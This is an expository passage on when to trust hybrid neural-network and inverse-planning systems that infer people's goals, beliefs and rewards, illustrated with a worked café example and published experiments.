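When a problem is too large for exact inference, users need another reason to believe a hybrid's answer. The usual reason is that the hybrid reports a goal that a person can read and a planner has scored. The strength of that reason depends on what it means to read a goal.

Suppose Ruth leaves her office to get coffee and walks to a café five minutes away, although there is another only two minutes away. An observer with a planner infers that she prefers the far café, with probability 0.83. This goal variable is named, since it stands for something people can put into words. A user can also edit it with a predictable effect. If the user changes it to "any coffee will do", the planner predicts that she will go to the near café, with probability 0.95. But the inferred goal may be wrong, because Ruth may have started work this week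 and not know about the near café.

The 0.83 depends on invented assumptions. The observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that Ruth prefers the far café and 0.8 that any coffee will do. If she prefers the far café, she goes there with probability 0.95. If any coffee will do, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and walks measured in minutes gives that walk a probability of exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + exp(−2)), or 0.047. Bayes' rule then gives 0.83.

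### What a user has to assume

The case for trusting a hybrid's answer has four premises:

1. The planner fixes what the goal variable means.
2. The planner's score, and not the network's guess, settles how the goals rank.
3. The network proposed the true goal or a close one.
4. The planner describes the agent well enough.

If the planner fixes what the goal variable means, the variable has a name and can be edited. For the inferred goal to be correct, the other premises usually have to hold too.

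"Prefers the far café" has a definite meaning in Ruth's case because the planner uses it to calculate her costs. If a language model supplies the score, the meaning depends on how that model handles the words. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses the standard inverse-planning formula but approximates each action's probability with a language model's likelihoods. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, gets every conditional probability this way. A hypothesis's label can then fail to match its content, as happened when LIMP used a small language model that couldn't recognize hindering.

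One way to check the language model's scores is to compare them with a real planner's wherever one is available. Gelpí and colleagues did this on ten routes through their map of three restaurants. Their exact model assumed that a diner takes the shortest path to their favourite restaurant, expects each restaurant to be open with probability 0.95, and makes a random move 1% of the time. The preferences inferred with GPT-4o as the scorer correlated with the exact model's at r = 0.94. The correlation was significant for all seven language models they tried, but the lowest was 0.546, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

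This experiment also helps explain why their method beat a single prompt. When the language models did the final Bayesian calculation themselves, only three of the seven still correlated significantly with the exact model, though GPT-4o did equally well either way. Doing that calculation with ordinary arithmetic therefore matters most for weaker models. It also lets a user look up which estimate made one hypothesis the most probable. A planner was easy to write for this map, but in the open-ended scenes where language models are most useful, there is often no planner to compare them with.

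Even when a system has a planner, the network can still determine how the goals are ranked. This happens in NOPA, the household helper of Puig and colleagues, which uses its planner only as a filter. Importance weights correct the network's influence on the ranking, and in the Construction experiment they compensated for an inaccurate network. If the proposal probability is hard to calculate, the observer can instead score each distinct goal once, by its prior times its likelihood, and ignore how often the network proposed it. Suppose the network in the four-door example proposed A, B and D but not C. Their scores are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04, which become 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21 after dividing by the total. The correct values, with C included, are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20. With this shortcut, the network affects only which goals are on the list. The shortcut needs a planner that returns probabilities,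 and it doesn't work for continuous quantities such as a preferred speed, where the same value almost never comes up twice.

The planner's score can depend on guesses, because a planner rarely considers every possible plan. If Ruth's observer overlooked the two-minute route, the five-minute walk would look like the only way to get coffee. Its probability under "any coffee will do" would rise from 0.047 to 1, and the probability that she prefers the far café would fall from 0.83 to 0.19. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for learning tasks from a few demonstrations, guards against this by collecting both plans that fit the demonstration and plans from a planner that starts with the task and looks for ways to do it. The method also combines the costs of many sampled ways to carry out each plan, because using only the lowest cost would make the score depend more on luck when the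 planner has little time.

### Missing goals and mistaken people

If the network never proposes the true goal, the planner can only rank wrong ones. Exact inference has a similar problem, because it scores only the goals on a list written by a person, who may omit the true goal.

A partial remedy is to add a hypothesis called "something else", which gives every possible move the same probability. Suppose an agent has five possible moves at each step, so "something else" gives each a probability of 0.2, while every listed goal gives each observed move a probability of only 0.1. After ten moves, the odds of "something else" against the listed goals have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even if its probability started at 1%, it is now about 91%, and the observer can ask for more proposals or stop acting on the ones it has. The joystick-controlled robot arm does something similar when it returns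 control to a person whose movements fit none of its suggestions.

But this works only if the listed goals fit the observed moves badly. If a person is fetching a glass and the list contains "fetch a plate" from the same cupboard, the wrong goal may give each move a probability of 0.6. Ten such moves are then about 59,000 times less probable under "something else" than under "fetch a plate". The wrong goal is close enough if a helper only opens the cupboard, but not if the helper hands over a plate.

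Ruth's case is harder because the planner gives a misleading answer even though every relevant goal is on the list. It assumes that she knows about both cafés, so her ignorance looks like a preference. If the observer instead allows a 50% chance that she doesn't know about the near café, the probability that she prefers the far one falls from 0.83 to 0.32. This calculation assumes that, if she doesn't know about the near café, she would go to the far one with probability 0.95 even if any coffee would do.

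A hybrid makes this change fairly easy, since a user can replace the planner and score the same proposals again. But someone has to think of the mistake first. Allowing for more mistakes also adds hypotheses and makes the answers less certain, because a user can't tell from a single walk whether it reflects a preference or a gap in the walker's knowledge.

Choices forced by circumstances can also be mistaken for preferences. Gelpí and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an office worker wants to book a restaurant for a coworker's birthday and has seen her choose four meals. In three of them, illness or a lack of options kept her from eating what she likes. Prompting a language model directly gave a total probability of 0.622 to hypotheses that she likes plain or comfort food, and only 0.047 to two that matched her real tastes for Thai and Indian food. The method that estimated how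 likely each choice was in its circumstances gave those two 0.371. This is a single invented case, but it shows how an explicit likelihood can help even when it comes from a language model.

There is little direct evidence on how well hybrids work when agents don't behave as the planner assumes. The best test is the inattentive driver in Jha and colleagues' experiments, where the hybrid still beat the alternatives. A network that proposes better goals can't correct this mismatch, because the planner would still score those goals wrongly.

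### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the planner describes Ruth perfectly, her behaviour may not reveal her reward. Suppose one route to a café goes through a park, and walking takes no effort. Under one reward, coffee is worth 2 and the park is worth nothing. Under another, coffee is still worth 2, but entering the park is worth 3 and leaving it is worth −3. If every walk ends at a café or back at the office, the gains and losses from the park cancel out, and the two rewards predict the same behaviour. However many walks an observer sees, they can't tell whether Ruth is indifferent to the park or likes arriving there and dislikes leaving.

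The difference matters when something changes, such as the city putting a bench in the park so that a walk can end there. With β = 1, the predicted probability that Ruth will choose coffee over the bench is 0.88 under the first reward and 0.27 under the second.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the general rule. Take any reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s, and any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. The reward

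r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

leads to the same behaviour as r. Here E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the situations that could come next, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. In Ruth's case γ is 1, and Φ is −3 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, two economists, with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity when the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves in every situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also leaves the reward open in situations that the agent never reaches.

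Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. Kang's example is a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, which specifies the reward for replacing an engine and infers the rest. Ruth's observer could set the reward for walking back to the office to always be 0. This rules out the second reward, under which that walk has a reward of -3 if she starts from the park. But no amount of data can show that the chosen value is right. If Ruth hates leaving the park, the observer will infer a simple but wrong reward that fits every walk.

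Another approach, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, tries to separate the real reward from Φ. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an imitation, and gives the classifier separate parts for the reward and for Φ. Kang explains that the method recovers the real reward only under strict conditions: the reward depends only on the situation, each action always has the same outcome in a given situation, the observed situations are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

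Hybrids that choose from a list of named goals mostly avoid the ambiguity, because whoever wrote the list gave each goal one reward. That choice is an assumption, like the economists' fixed payoff. The ambiguity returns when a network infers the numbers in a reward. In the example of the two walking friends, the inferred speeds depended on how much the observer assumed they cared about staying together. Seeing more of the same behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity, but seeing how people act when circumstances change can. For example, if Ruth walks past the new bench day after day, the second reward becomes hard to believe.

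### Networks with labelled beliefs and desires

Some networks have parts with readable names but don't use a planner to score possible goals. *IPOMDP-Net* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) builds nested belief updates and a simple planner into the layers of a network. The planner chooses the network's actions and predicts the other agent's.

The network's internal state is easier to read than that of most networks. One of its test games has two agents and two doors, with a tiger behind one door and gold behind the other. The network represents the other agent's mind as a set of samples, each made up of eight numbers. These numbers include how likely the other agent thinks it is that the tiger is on the left, how well that agent hears, and its rewards for finding the gold or the tiger.

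However, the network was trained only to choose good actions, so its numbers don't have to be true. Han and Gmytrasiewicz found that the part that updates beliefs had learned nearly the right rules for how the world changes, while the planning part had learned different ones. They call the result an "incorrect" but useful model because its errors made up for the planner's simplifications. In their largest maze, the trained network earned −0.88 on average and a version with the true model −0.99, a difference within the margin of error. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the named parts are correct.

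*SIPOMDPLite-Net* (2022) simplifies the design and learns from expert demonstrations. It outperformed the experts in some tasks, but this again measures its actions, not whether its parts describe any agent. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* offers an explicit alternative to both networks, a sampling method that uses Bayesian inference to learn another agent's beliefs, preferences and rationality.

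A network can also learn to name goals directly from labeled examples. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize a cooking partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, using correct labels supplied by the game. During play, the network's output helps a second agent choose among several learned strategies to suit its partner. No planner checks whether someone who wanted an onion would have moved that way.

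*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of labelled channels. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places of six types, including places to eat, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. On each walk, a pedestrian picks a type, then a place of that type that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

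The network infers a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks, then combines these with five recent walks to infer which places the pedestrian believes are open. The part that predicts the destination receives only the probabilities for these preferences and beliefs and a summary of the current walk. Because it never gets the past walks directly, a user can edit a preference or belief and see how the prediction changes. Training used 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, with the true beliefs, preferences and destinations as labels.

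| Share of the path seen | Network: correct destination | Inverse planning: correct destination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The network's lead at the halfway point is about seven walks out of 480, which could easily be chance. With pedestrians who were not in the training data, inverse planning led 40.4% to 36.1% at the same point. Inverse planning had an advantage because it assumes nearly shortest paths, and the simulator produced the walks that way. The network also averages over all the steps of a walk, so the last position, which reveals the destination, has little influence. The two methods might work well together, using the network's inferred preferences to generate proposals and the planner to score them.

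The readable channels may also reduce accuracy. In the main tests, the network with these channels usually did better than one that had the same labels but could use the past walks directly. But when Doering and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the network with direct access got 25.3% correct and the one with readable channels got 19.6%.

Editing the desires had a clear effect. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred preferences with those typical of another type of place raised the probability of going to such a place by 0.135 to 0.344 on average, depending on the test and on how the researchers built the replacement. Editing the belief channel had much less effect than its name implies. Marking the destination as closed lowered the probability of going there by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. Pedestrians in the simulator never go to a place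 they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

Doering and colleagues also made the same edits to the simulated pedestrians and compared the pedestrians' new destinations with the network's. The network's first choice matched 6% to 22% of the time, most often after desire edits. A random guess would match about 4% of the time. Even a perfect network would often miss, because the simulator picks each new destination at random from several plausible ones.

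The inferred beliefs were not very accurate either. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of "closed" labels that are right with the share of closed places that the network finds. The network's F1 for false beliefs was 33.3% on the validation data and about 39% on the test data, while labelling every place as closed would score about 24%. The network's overall accuracy was 76.1%, below the roughly 87% that labelling every place as open would achieve. F1 rose to about 52% when the simulator produced more false beliefs to learn from, so the low scores are partly due to a lack of examples.

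Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of predicted destinations by less than one percentage point, so correct destinations are not evidence that the inferred beliefs are correct. In an inverse planner, beliefs would have a larger effect on the predictions, because the planner would rule out any place the pedestrian believes is closed.

### Checks a user can run

The user can check the hybrid on a problem small enough for exact inference. With four blocks instead of ten, Alice has six possible pairs, and there are only 12 joint hypotheses about her and Bob. The user can then compare all the probabilities from the two methods, not only the top answers, because a helper may act differently at 0.6 than at 0.9. Agreement shows that the sampling works on small problems, but not that the planner is right, because both methods use the same planner.

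To test for missing goals, the user can run episodes with known goals and count how often the proposals include the true one. Even if they include it in 100 out of 100 episodes, the real failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A second test is to remove the true goal from the proposals. If the hybrid then gives another goal a probability of 0.95, it needs a "something else" hypothesis or another way to withhold an answer.

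The effective sample size is worth recording at every step, but it can't reveal a missing goal, so the user should also do a second run with a different proposer, such as one that draws half its proposals uniformly at random. If the answer changes a lot, at least one of the two runs was unreliable.

Editing the goal variable tests whether it has the effect its name implies. The user changes one goal or belief, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the direction and size of the resulting change with what an agent in that state would do. The belief edits by Doering and colleagues show that checking the direction alone isn't enough. In a laboratory, researchers can give people goals and compare their movements with the planner's predictions. Outside the laboratory, Doering and colleagues suggest using events such as a publicly announced closure, which should change people's beliefs at a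 known time.

Finally, the user can score the same proposals with a different planner, such as one with a lower β or one that allows for gaps in the agent's knowledge. If the answer changes as much as it did for Ruth, from 0.83 to 0.32, it depends on an assumption that the observed behaviour can't settle. A new observation might settle it, such as where Ruth goes the day after someone tells her about the near café. If she still walks to the far one, the probability that she prefers it rises to about 0.9, and if she switches, it falls to about 0.02.
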